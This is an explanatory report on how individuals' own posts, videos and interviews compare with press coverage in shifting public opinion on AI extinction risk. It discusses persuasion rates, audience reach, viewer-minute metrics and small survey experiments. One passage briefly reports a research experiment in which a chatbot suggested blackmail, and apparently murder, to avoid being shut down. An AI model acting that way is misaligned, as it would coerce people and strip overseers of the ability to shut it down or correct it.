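# How direct communication by individuals and press coverage shift public opinion on AI risk

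## What is being compared, and how a change in opinion is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. Two months later the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the same sentence, and 70% did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses that figure as a benchmark.

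People hear about AI risk in two main ways: from individuals who speak or write to them directly, and from journalists. To compare how much each shifts public opinion, we need to know how many people each reaches, how much a single exposure changes their views, what repetition adds and how long the change lasts. Economists and political scientists have developed ways to measure these things for elections, advertising and charity appeals. The same measures can be used unchanged for AI risk, but the effects may differ in size, since a voter who has heard about taxes for thirty years probably has less left to learn than one who first heard last week that AI could cause human extinction.

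### Direct channels, press coverage and mixed items

A direct channel, such as a speech, post, video, podcast or letter, brings an individual's own words to an audience without a journalist selecting or editing them. Press coverage means reports and broadcasts that a news organisation selects and edits. A mixed item is an individual's own argument that a news organisation publishes or broadcasts.

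One resignation in September 2026 produced all of these within ten days. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had drawn over 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) appeared. The post is a direct channel. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) is press coverage, although it reports what he wrote, because journalists decided which of his claims to pass on and added that others inside and outside the industry shared his concerns.

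His television interview a week later, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), is a mixed item. Coxon gave his own answers, but Geoff Bennett asked the questions, and the programme linked the interview to OpenAI's announcement of six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. The web page for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) has both a written report, which is press coverage, and a video of an extended interview, which is mixed.

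Opinion articles, like interviews, count as mixed items. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in Time magazine for shutting down advanced AI development. The argument was his, but Time's editors chose to publish it, and it carried the magazine's name. Readers later discussed the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. It still counts as mixed there, because Time's editors had selected it before the forum's readers saw it.

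These labels describe routes, and one person can receive the same warning by several of them. Someone who read Coxon's post on Tuesday and watched him on television the following week belongs to both audiences. Adding the two audiences counts that person twice, and if that person later changes their mind, researchers cannot tell from that alone which exposure caused it.

### What "changing opinion" can mean

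Studies in this area measure at least five outcomes. The first is the estimated probability of catastrophe, which AI researchers call "p(doom)"; Axios gives typical figures of 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. The second is worry, which does not necessarily rise or fall with that estimate. The third is salience, or how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. The fourth is support for a government or company policy, such as requiring licences for large AI models. The fifth is action, such as writing to a legislator, donating or joining a group.

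A message can change one of these without changing the others because each also depends on things other than the message. Someone may raise their estimate from 5% to 15% but feel no more worried if they think the danger is sixty years away. Salience is relative, so AI can rise on a list of concerns only if something else falls, and people may still rank the price of food above it. To support a policy, people also have to believe it would work, and their support often depends on which politicians back it. Taking action takes time or money.

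The size of a measured change also depends on how many people agreed at the start and which answers are counted. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and average confidence in that estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

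That last question doesn't quite measure salience either, because a person can agree that AI belongs "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking anything lower.

Research on other subjects shows the same unevenness. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment on cable news with participants who were overwhelmingly pro-Trump Republicans and disliked CNN. They explain in the *Priority Theme Spotlight* of EGAP, a research network on governance and politics, that participants became more likely to reject the statement that if Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). Participants' attitudes towards CNN did not change.

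### Random assignment, and what goes wrong without it

Someone already anxious about AI is more likely to click on a video about it, so comparing viewers with non-viewers mixes the video's effect with differences that existed beforehand. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets the message, which makes the two groups alike beforehand except for chance differences. Any later difference between the groups is then the effect of the message plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. The average effect is the difference between the groups' mean outcomes. If 54% of the people who got the message and 50% of those who didn't call AI a serious danger, the average effect is four percentage points. Some individuals' opinions may have changed much more than that, and a few may have moved in the opposite direction.

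A cheaper method is to question a single group before and after. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) includes this design mainly as a "bad example", partly because other events between the two measurements can also change opinion. In 1940, France fell while students in a classroom study were reading Nazi propaganda, and the change in their attitudes seemed more likely to have come from the defeat than from the reading. Two polls on AI risk, taken a month before and a month after Coxon's resignation, would have the same weakness because respondents were also exposed to other AI news that autumn.

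Asking people for their opinion beforehand can also change the answer they give later. A question about extinction may prompt them to consider the subject for the first time and then listen to the speaker with it in mind. *Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter, gives an example from language teaching. Children who trained with a computer game did much better on a comprehension test the second time, but another group that had received only ordinary lessons improved just as much, so the gain was not evidence that the game worked.

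Respondents may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear and say it, which is called a demand effect. The evidence from properly randomised studies is fairly reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for the problem with over 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are robust to it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks, and estimated bounds on the distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they call modest. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), also judges the likely impact limited. A distortion of 0.13 standard deviations is modest compared with a large effect, but on a yes-or-no question that divides the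 public evenly it equals about 6.5 percentage points, and many real messages move people by less than that.

The Harvard survey had no control group, so these problems apply to it, though not equally. Its talk, discussion and questions lasted about an hour, too short for outside news to matter much. Social pressure is a more serious problem, because the audience had just spent that hour with a speaker who argued for one answer and had co-written the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the pressure and note that anonymous polling reduces it without removing it. Of roughly 180 people present, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the 89 who did both may have been the most engaged. A lottery for seats, with the losers answering the same questions that evening, would have provided a control group. Without one, the six-point rise is probably partly real, but nobody can say how much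 of it is.

A study can reasonably ask people for their opinion twice. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses earlier work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who recommended before-and-after questions "whenever possible" in randomised experiments because they make the estimates more precise. It cautions that this recommendation rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

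### The persuasion rate

Outside the laboratory, many people assigned to get a message never see it, for example because they throw away a campaign leaflet without reading it. The average effect of *sending* the message therefore understates its effect on those who read it. It also doesn't account for how many people already agreed with the message.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan devised a measure that adjusts for both, in a 2007 study of Fox News and voting. It is the persuasion rate: the share of people who were exposed, and did not already hold a view, who adopt it because of the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used it to put studies of voters, shoppers, donors and investors on one scale. The formula is

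f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here y is the share of a group that holds the view, e is the share exposed to the message, and y0 is the share that would hold the view with no message. T marks the treated group and C marks the control group.

The formula comes from comparing the share of each group that holds the view. That share is the sum of y0, the share that would have held it anyway, and e × f × (1 − y0), the share that the message reached and converted. Subtracting group C's sum from group T's cancels the first y0 and leaves yT − yC = (eT − eC) × f × (1 − y0). Dividing both sides by (eT − eC) × (1 − y0) gives f.

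In an invented example, a campaign about AI risk runs in some randomly chosen towns. Afterwards, 60% of people there are concerned about AI, against 57% in the other towns. In the campaign towns 40% of people saw the message, as did 10% in the other towns, because the videos spread. The gap in concern is 3 points and the gap in exposure is 30 points, so exposure raised concern by 3/30, or 10 points, among those it reached. The share who would be concerned without the message, y0, is the control towns' 57% minus the message's effect there. That effect is 10% of people times 10 points, or 1 point, so y0 is 56%. The other 44% could be persuaded, which gives a persuasion rate of 0.10/0.44, or about 23%. The campaign therefore convinced nearly a quarter of the unconvinced people who saw it, although concern differed by only 3 points between the two groups of towns.

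The persuasion rate can be surprisingly high when its denominator is small. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine mailers that raise turnout by one point in a population where 80% would vote anyway and only 10% of the treated group received one. The persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The Harvard figures also have a small denominator. Agreement rose from 93% to 96% among 89 people, which is a rise from 83 people to 85. Only six people were left to persuade and the net gain was two, so the persuasion rate would be a third if the event caused the whole change.

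For AI risk in general, the persuasion rate depends on how many people already agree. Suppose a message raises agreement by three points among those who see it. Where 70% already agree, as in the YouGov poll, that is a persuasion rate of 10%. Among Harvard undergraduates, about 40% of whom agreed in a 2024 survey, the same increase would be a persuasion rate of 5%. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) explains that average effects measure how many people are moved, while the persuasion rate measures how well the message works on those who did not already agree. The average effect is usually more useful for judging changes in public opinion as a whole.

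Researchers often have to guess how many people saw a message, and the result can depend heavily on that guess. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, reports a persuasion rate of 0.94% under its most generous assumption about how many Twitter users could have seen the messages. If only a tenth of that audience saw them, the same donations give a rate of about 9.45%.

More fundamentally, Jun and Lee (2018) show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that f need not be a true share of any group of people, because those who see a message may differ from those who do not. Suppose the mailers in the example above had raised turnout by three points instead of one. The formula would then give 150%, which is impossible for a share. This could happen if the mailers went mostly to people who rarely vote, so that 80% was the wrong starting point for them. In the published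 version of the paper, Jun and Lee conclude that the usual measure often overstates persuasion.

They instead give a range, assuming that the message turns nobody against the view. For the invented towns, the lower limit is 7%, which is the 3-point gap divided by the 43% of the control group who were unconcerned. The upper limit is 100%, because fewer people saw the campaign (40%) than ended up concerned (60%), and the data cannot rule out that it would have persuaded everyone else. So the 23% is reliable only if people who saw the message resembled people who did not.

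### Reach multiplied by effect

For the comparison between an individual's words and press coverage, the central equation is shorter:

shift in the whole population = share reached × average effect among those reached

A large effect on a small audience becomes a small effect on the national average, because a message doesn't change the views of people it never reaches. If a podcast interview reached 5% of adults and raised the share of them concerned about AI by 6 percentage points, the national share would rise by 0.05 × 6, or 0.3 points. A news story that reached 60% of adults and raised concern among them by half a point would have the same national effect, since 0.60 × 0.5 is also 0.3. In a country of 100 million adults, either one would add 300,000 concerned people, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would not detect the change.

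The equation holds only when the effect is measured among the people the message reached. Survey experiments usually show a message to whoever is in the sample, including people who would never have chosen it. Outside experiments, people choose what to watch or read, and the Harvard audience consisted largely of people who already agreed. The equation also leaves out conversation. If podcast listeners repeat the argument to their families, the interview reaches more people than its audience figures include, and its effect on the country is larger than the equation implies.

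## How many people each channel reaches, and which people

A channel's effect on public opinion depends partly on the share of people it reaches, which nobody measures directly. Websites and apps count activity on a screen, and pollsters count people who remember using a source, but neither count shows how many people took in a message.

### Views, impressions, listeners and minutes

An impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen. A person who scrolls past a warning about AI three times without reading it adds three impressions. The "views" that X shows under a post are close to impressions, so Jacob Coxon's 110 million views could have come from far fewer than 110 million people. On YouTube and TikTok, a view means that a video started to play, though the platforms differ on how long it must play to count. One person can add several views there too.

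Podcast companies usually count downloads, including episodes that a phone downloaded automatically and nobody played. Survey researchers count people who remember listening. Total minutes watched or heard are a better sign of attention, but they don't show how many people were in the audience. For example, 600 minutes could come from ten people who each watched for an hour or from 1,200 people who each left after thirty seconds.

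A channel can take up more listening time than another but reach fewer people with news. Pew Research Center's newsletter *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* cites an Edison Research estimate that podcasts take up 40% of the time Americans spend on spoken-word audio, and talk radio 39%. But 44% of US adults get news from radio at least sometimes, while only 32% get it from podcasts. The comparison is rough because the time figures include podcasts that have nothing to do with news.

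A clip's view count can be much higher than the number of people who watch all of it. In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), a comparison of YouTube channels, the creator of The Inside View posted statistics for his most popular clip, a TikTok about AI with 1.4 million views. TikTok reported that 15.5% of viewers, or about 217,000, watched the whole clip, although its retention figures showed only 10% still watching at the end. About 11,000 people went on to follow the account, less than 1% of the views. Even the people who finished the clip may not have understood or believed it.

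Email has the same problem. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*, 62% of people who get news from email newsletters usually don't read most of the ones they receive.

### Where people get news

Surveys avoid counting the same person twice, but people misremember how often they follow the news. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports a survey of 5,166 American adults from August 2026. Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) reports answers from a year earlier about "news influencers", meaning individuals with a large social media following who often post about news or political or social issues. In the table, the influencer row counts people who regularly get news from influencers, and the other rows count people who get news from each source often or sometimes.

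| Source of news (% of US adults) | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News websites or apps | 66 | 59 | 69 | 73 | 61 |
| Television | 63 | 46 | 53 | 72 | 84 |
| Social media | 59 | 75 | 69 | 53 | 37 |
| Podcasts | 32 | 37 | 37 | 30 | 22 |
| News influencers (2025) | 21 | 38 | 23 | 16 | 8 |

Adults under 30 are nearly five times as likely as those over 65 to regularly get news from influencers. The age gap is much smaller for podcasts. Almost half of the youngest group and more than four-fifths of the oldest still get news from television at least sometimes.

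Social media is growing as a news source in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say Social Media Is an Important News Source* (2026) found that 58% of adults call it an important way to keep up with the news, up from 43% in 2022, though only 13% call it the most important way. Matsa's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026) reports that 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020.

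The five rows don't cleanly separate direct channels from press coverage. Someone who watches a CNN clip on Instagram gets news from social media, but the clip is press coverage. Podcasts also mix the two. *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2025) found that 61% of people who get news from podcasts at least sometimes choose shows where hosts or guests give opinions, and 58% choose shows that summarise the day's main stories. News organisations often produce these summary shows. Influencers are the closest of the five to a direct channel. Among people who regularly get news from influencers, 52% think most of the ones they follow are independent, and only 10% think most of them have a connection to a news organisation.

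The pattern is similar abroad. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers news use over the past week in 48 countries and territories. Social media and video networks supplied news to 54% of respondents, television to 52%, news organisations' websites and apps to 51%, and news podcasts to 11%. Creators who focus on news reached 27%. The surveys were online, so they slightly over-represent people who get their news online.

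Most of the creators' audience also gets news from journalists. Reuters Institute found that people who use creators consume more traditional media than the average respondent, and only 3% said that creators met all their news needs. Among Americans, the figure is also 3%, and another 12% rely on creators for most of their news, according to Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026). So a creator who warns about AI mostly reaches people whom the press can also reach, along with a smaller number who would otherwise hear nothing.

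An individual can reach more people in one age group than a large news organisation does. Hugo Travers, a French creator who explains the news on YouTube and TikTok as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28% of French people under 35, twice the share that the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper Le Figaro reaches.

### Audiences for warnings about AI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, began making long YouTube videos about AI risk in 2025 on a channel called AI in Context. The first dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. A second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours. On average, people watched a little over nine minutes per view, or about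 a third of each video.

These are large numbers for a new channel, but small relative to the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. If every view of the *AI 2027* video had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached about 3% of them. The true share must be lower, because some viewers live elsewhere and others watched more than once.

Other successes are of a similar size. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports 5.8 million YouTube views for the trailer of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from advanced AI. A trailer lasts only a couple of minutes, though, and its view count is weak evidence of how many people saw the film. A video on the YouTube channel Species, about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, had 10 million views. It flopped at first,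 but Drew Spartz, who runs the channel, told an audience at a Berkeley event that it took off after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's research paper.

Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, appears prominently in the trailer. He also appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a video about superhuman AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls that video viral but doesn't give a view count, so its reach can't be compared with that of the others.

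Long podcast interviews usually reach fewer people, apart from appearances on exceptionally large shows such as Joe Rogan's. The creator of the YouTube channel *The Inside View* counted about 1 million views for podcast episodes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The institute's whole YouTube channel had 17 million, about 12 million of them from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He also found that viewers watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video on his own channel, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. For a two-hour interview, 12% would be more than 14 minutes, against about five for the short video, so a podcast may give the average viewer more of the argument even if most of the audience leaves early. YouTube figures also leave out people who only listen, and the host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, an AI podcast, says he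 gets more engagement from audio.

The press can reach far more people than any of these. About 31% of American adults, or more than 80 million people, often get news from television, according to Atske. That figure covers every programme and subject, so it is an upper limit on how many regular viewers a story about AI risk could reach. If one in ten of them saw an item about AI, it would reach about 3% of adults. That is the most the *AI 2027* video could have reached in the United States, and a news item can reach that many people in an evening.

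Nearly everyone hears about the biggest news stories. Shortly after the November 2026 midterm elections, Pew Research Center found that nine in ten Americans had heard the results. Awareness of AI is similarly widespread. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 96% of adults had heard at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. The question covers AI of every kind, so someone who has heard a lot about chatbots may have heard nothing about the risk of extinction.

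### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted a single number for comparing channels of very different sizes. Their model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does per dollar. They began with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get. Abramovitch and Chen use this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

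Multiplying the first three terms gives the unadjusted number of minutes watched. If people watch a third of a ten-minute video on average, 90,000 views come to 300,000 minutes. Abramovitch and Chen used creators' own data where they could get it. Otherwise, they took view counts from YouTube and assumed that people watched 33% of each video.

Qa is the quality of the audience. It equals 1 for an average person and rises with a viewer's influence, resources or ability to help. Most values should fall between 0.1 and 100, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well a minute of the video conveys what matters compared with a minute by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. If you would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 1/2. Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator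 wants viewers to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite message. If a funder most wants people to change careers and thinks "pause AI" is half as good a message, they would give a "pause AI" video a Qm of 0.5.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's channel. Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, so they assumed the channel cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million in total. That gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. They set Qa at 12, and Qf is 1 by definition. The channel's total weight was also 12, which implies a Qm of 1. Multiplying the minutes by 12 gives 379 million adjusted minutes, or 379 per dollar.

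Good AI safety channels generally achieved 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen calculated that paying to promote a video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, which also comes to about 8 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen tripled the Super Bowl figure to 24 because the viewers were mostly American. Neither advertising price includes production costs.

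Miles's advantage over the Super Bowl depends heavily on the weights. He gets about four times as many unadjusted minutes per dollar, but about sixteen times as many adjusted minutes. In the comments, Abramovitch suggested using income as a rough guide to audience quality (Qa), which would give the average American a Qa of 7 instead of 3. The Super Bowl would then score above 50.

Even without any weights, the *AI 2027* video was cheap per hour watched. 80,000 Hours put its full cost, including staff time, at about $160,000, or 11 cents an hour (about 0.2 cents a minute). The MechaHitler video cost about 40 cents an hour. Costs are uncertain too. Abramovitch and Chen had put the *AI 2027* video at $126,000, using figures that 80,000 Hours gave them earlier.

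### Objections to the measure

The largest objection came from the creator of The Inside View, who pointed out that his TikTok clips had 4.15 million minutes of watch time, about ten times the estimate. At a cost of $26,000, that is 160 minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the published table. Abramovitch answered that he had asked for minutes but received views, so he had estimated the rest. The creator replied that the request had come on the day of publication, when he was away from his computer. Abramovitch defended including weeks of unpaid work in the cost figure, because otherwise a channel could look cheap by not paying its staff for a while.

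The weights caused a longer argument. Abramovitch and Chen had given The Inside View a total weight of 0.2 on YouTube and 0.1 on TikTok, while its creator put them at 2.7 and 2.0. Another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok could take in a message with anything like the fidelity the creator had assumed, and the creator halved his TikTok figure to 1.0. His weights for the same videos were still at least ten times Abramovitch and Chen's.

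Abramovitch replied that he had always meant people to enter their own weights, and had published the spreadsheet so that they could. Chen said he didn't expect people to agree on quality. Abramovitch also said he rated Miles's audience so highly because of the answers he got when he asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event, and he granted that this biased the answers towards people around AI safety in that city.

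Some of the podcasts also bought views through advertising. The critic argued that if nearly all of a channel's views come from advertisements, minutes per dollar only measures the price of advertising. He suggested checking likes, and said that 50 likes on 20,000 views is 20 to 40 times too few for a video that people found by themselves. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes the advertising budget, and that paying to distribute a good video can be sensible. This is a fair answer about cost, but it doesn't do much to show that the videos persuade people, because viewers who didn't seek out a video may not be paying attention.

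The audience weight, Qa, is wrong for measuring public opinion. It was built for funders who hope to recruit researchers, and Abramovitch says he would rather attract a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. An opinion poll counts both equally. To estimate a shift in American opinion, Qa should be 1 for every adult in the country and 0 for everyone outside it. On that basis, about two-thirds of The Inside View's TikTok audience would not count, because only 33% of it is in the United States.

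Minutes watched also don't measure whether viewers changed their minds. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. The formula treats them as equal, so one fan who watches for 100 minutes counts as much as 100 newcomers who watch for one minute each. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute, compared with a long podcast or a book. He may be right that longer works are more likely to prompt actions such as changing careers, but the 100 newcomers probably matter more for a poll that asks whether people have considered the risk.

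80,000 Hours says it also lacks good data on who watches its videos and whether they change what people do. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Most of the follow-up actions it can count happen on YouTube. The *AI 2027* video brought in about 197,000 new subscribers and the MechaHitler video about 50,000, or roughly two for every hundred views. This suggests that some viewers wanted more videos like these, but people who were already worried about AI might subscribe as readily as those who had just become worried.

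### Who chooses the subject and who meets it by accident

Someone who searches for a three-hour interview about AI and extinction has usually heard the idea already and found it interesting. The Harvard audience is an extreme case of this self-selection, since nearly all of them agreed before the talk that AI risk should be a global priority.

A news bulletin covers many subjects, so a viewer waiting for the weather forecast may sit through two minutes on AI first. Television also reaches people whom podcasts tend to miss. In Atske's figures, 69% of adults with no education beyond high school get news from television at least sometimes, compared with 56% of college graduates. For podcasts, the figures are 26% and 39%. Education is only a rough guide to what people know about AI, but the difference suggests that podcasts reach better-informed people more easily.

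Whether people seek out a message or come across it by chance varies with their age and the type of content, not only with whether it comes directly from an individual or through the press. *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Americans mostly get news by looking for it and 49% by happening to come across it. Among adults under 30, 73% mostly come across it, while 73% of those 65 and over mostly seek it out. For opinions, 64% mostly encounter them by chance and only 21% seek them out, but people are more likely to look for in-depth information. A short clip of somebody warning about AI is therefore likely to reach people who weren't looking for it, while a long interview is more often a deliberate choice.

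People often see news by accident in their social media feeds. In a Pew Research Center survey, 69% of people who regularly get news from influencers said they mostly happen to come across it. The Reuters Institute found that most people who see news on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are there for other reasons. Only 4% of the *AI 2027* video's traffic came from outside YouTube, so most viewers found it on the site. But recommendation software offers a video to people who resemble those who have already watched and enjoyed it, so it may never show the video to someone who has no interest in technology.

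Campaigners can reach people who weren't looking for content about AI risk by paying for videos on channels that already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one paid collaboration with another YouTube channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science series SciShow got 1.8 million. People who watch SciShow for the science came across AI risk there, much as they might in a news bulletin.

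A fellowship in Berkeley applied the same idea to creators whose usual subjects included romance novels and climate change. It required them to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She probably reaches people who would never subscribe to a channel about AI safety, but she mostly discusses AI's effects on jobs rather than the risk of extinction.

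Chance exposure matters most for the people who know least, because they rarely look for news. A quarter of the Reuters Institute's respondents are casual users, who typically see news about once a week and have little or no interest in it. In the United States, 16% of adults told Eddy and colleagues they don't follow the news at all. Most of these people will miss any single story or video, but they are more likely to hear about AI risk when it comes up in many places at once, including conversations with people who saw the story or video.

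## What one article or news clip does to views on AI risk

To test whether a warning about AI changes people's minds, researchers have paid people to read an article or watch a clip and then asked for their views on AI. View counts can't show this, because they record at most that the warning appeared on a screen. The researchers have mostly used items that news organisations had published, or imitations of them. Several were opinion articles or interviews, which combine an individual's direct communication with press coverage. None of the experiments gave one group an individual's own post and another group a reporter's account of the same argument, so they compare the two channels only indirectly.

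### Early tests on small groups

Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested how a single sentence affected support for developing AI, using a nationally representative online survey in the United States. Support was 55% among people who read that AI brings many dangers and could mean the end of humanity, 59% among people who read that AI could make everyone safer and solve many of the world's problems, and 58% among people who read neither sentence. The warning therefore lowered support by about three points. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

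The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, began testing real articles and videos in December 2022. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone in a given survey saw the same article or video. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) lists all ten items, including a short Vox explainer, a Washington Post opinion article, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

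Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, saw the item, and then estimated it again. Across all 500 people, the mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is close to the rise Kestin and Soares measured at their Harvard talk, but the lack of a control group weakens both results.

Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. She counted people as more aware if AI moved up their list or newly appeared on it. By that measure, awareness rose among 26% to 64% of people, depending on the item, and 40% on average. But if AI dropped down someone's list, she recorded no effect. Vasco Grilo, who read the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to a similar rule for the probability estimates, where a fall also counted as no effect. Otto answered that the paper also compared average estimates. The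 objection matters because some people change their answers at random. If 10% of participants moved AI up this way and 10% moved it down, the measure would show a 10% gain.

The CNN clip was especially effective at shifting views, and readers of the results disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller suggested that it was because of Hawking's reputation as a genius. Jakub Kraus pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking, yet its effects were unremarkable. He thought the reason might be the smooth delivery of James Barrat, the documentary filmmaker whose interview takes up most of the CNN clip. The clip and the article differ in format, outlet, speaker and argument, so either explanation could be right.

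The finding that videos worked better than articles has the same problem. The difference of 4.8 points was statistically significant, but the videos also had different speakers and content. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with written versions and found that the video did not produce the strongest emotional response.

### Did Yudkowsky's article beat the news reports?

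In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development. The table gives approximate rises in participants' mean estimate of extinction risk and in their concern, rated from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in estimated risk (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
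| --- | --- | --- |
| Time, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

The results don't clearly favor people arguing in their own voice over news reports. On estimated risk, the two Time articles, both arguments by named authors, average 7.5 points, and the other five items average 7.6. Yudkowsky's article ranks first, but the other Time article ties for last. On concern, both are behind CNN and The Economist. The two groups also overlap, because the CNBC and CNN items featured well-known individuals or professors.

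Groups of 50 are also too small to rank the items. Suppose individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is plausible if many people repeat their first answer and a few jump from 5% to 50%. The standard error of the difference between two groups' mean changes would then be 20 × √(2/50), or 4 points. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, much larger than Yudkowsky's 2-point lead over CNN and CNBC.

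Even the 7-point gap between the top and bottom of the table could be due to chance. If seven groups of 50 all read the same article, the highest and lowest results would differ by about 7.6 points on average, or 2.7 standard errors. A researcher would need roughly 1,570 people per item to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 2-point difference between two items.

The Observatory attributed the differences to trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. Trust may well matter, but people who take surveys on Prolific are not typical Americans. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, commenting on the Observatory's first study, called them quite liberal and educated, and wrote that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A sample of regular Fox viewers might have reversed the order.

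The Observatory also asked whether AI companies should stop training models more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share answering "yes" or "maybe" rose from 61% to 73%. Most of the initial 61% answered "maybe", and only 24% of respondents answered "yes". In one Fox News group, the share answering "yes" fell.

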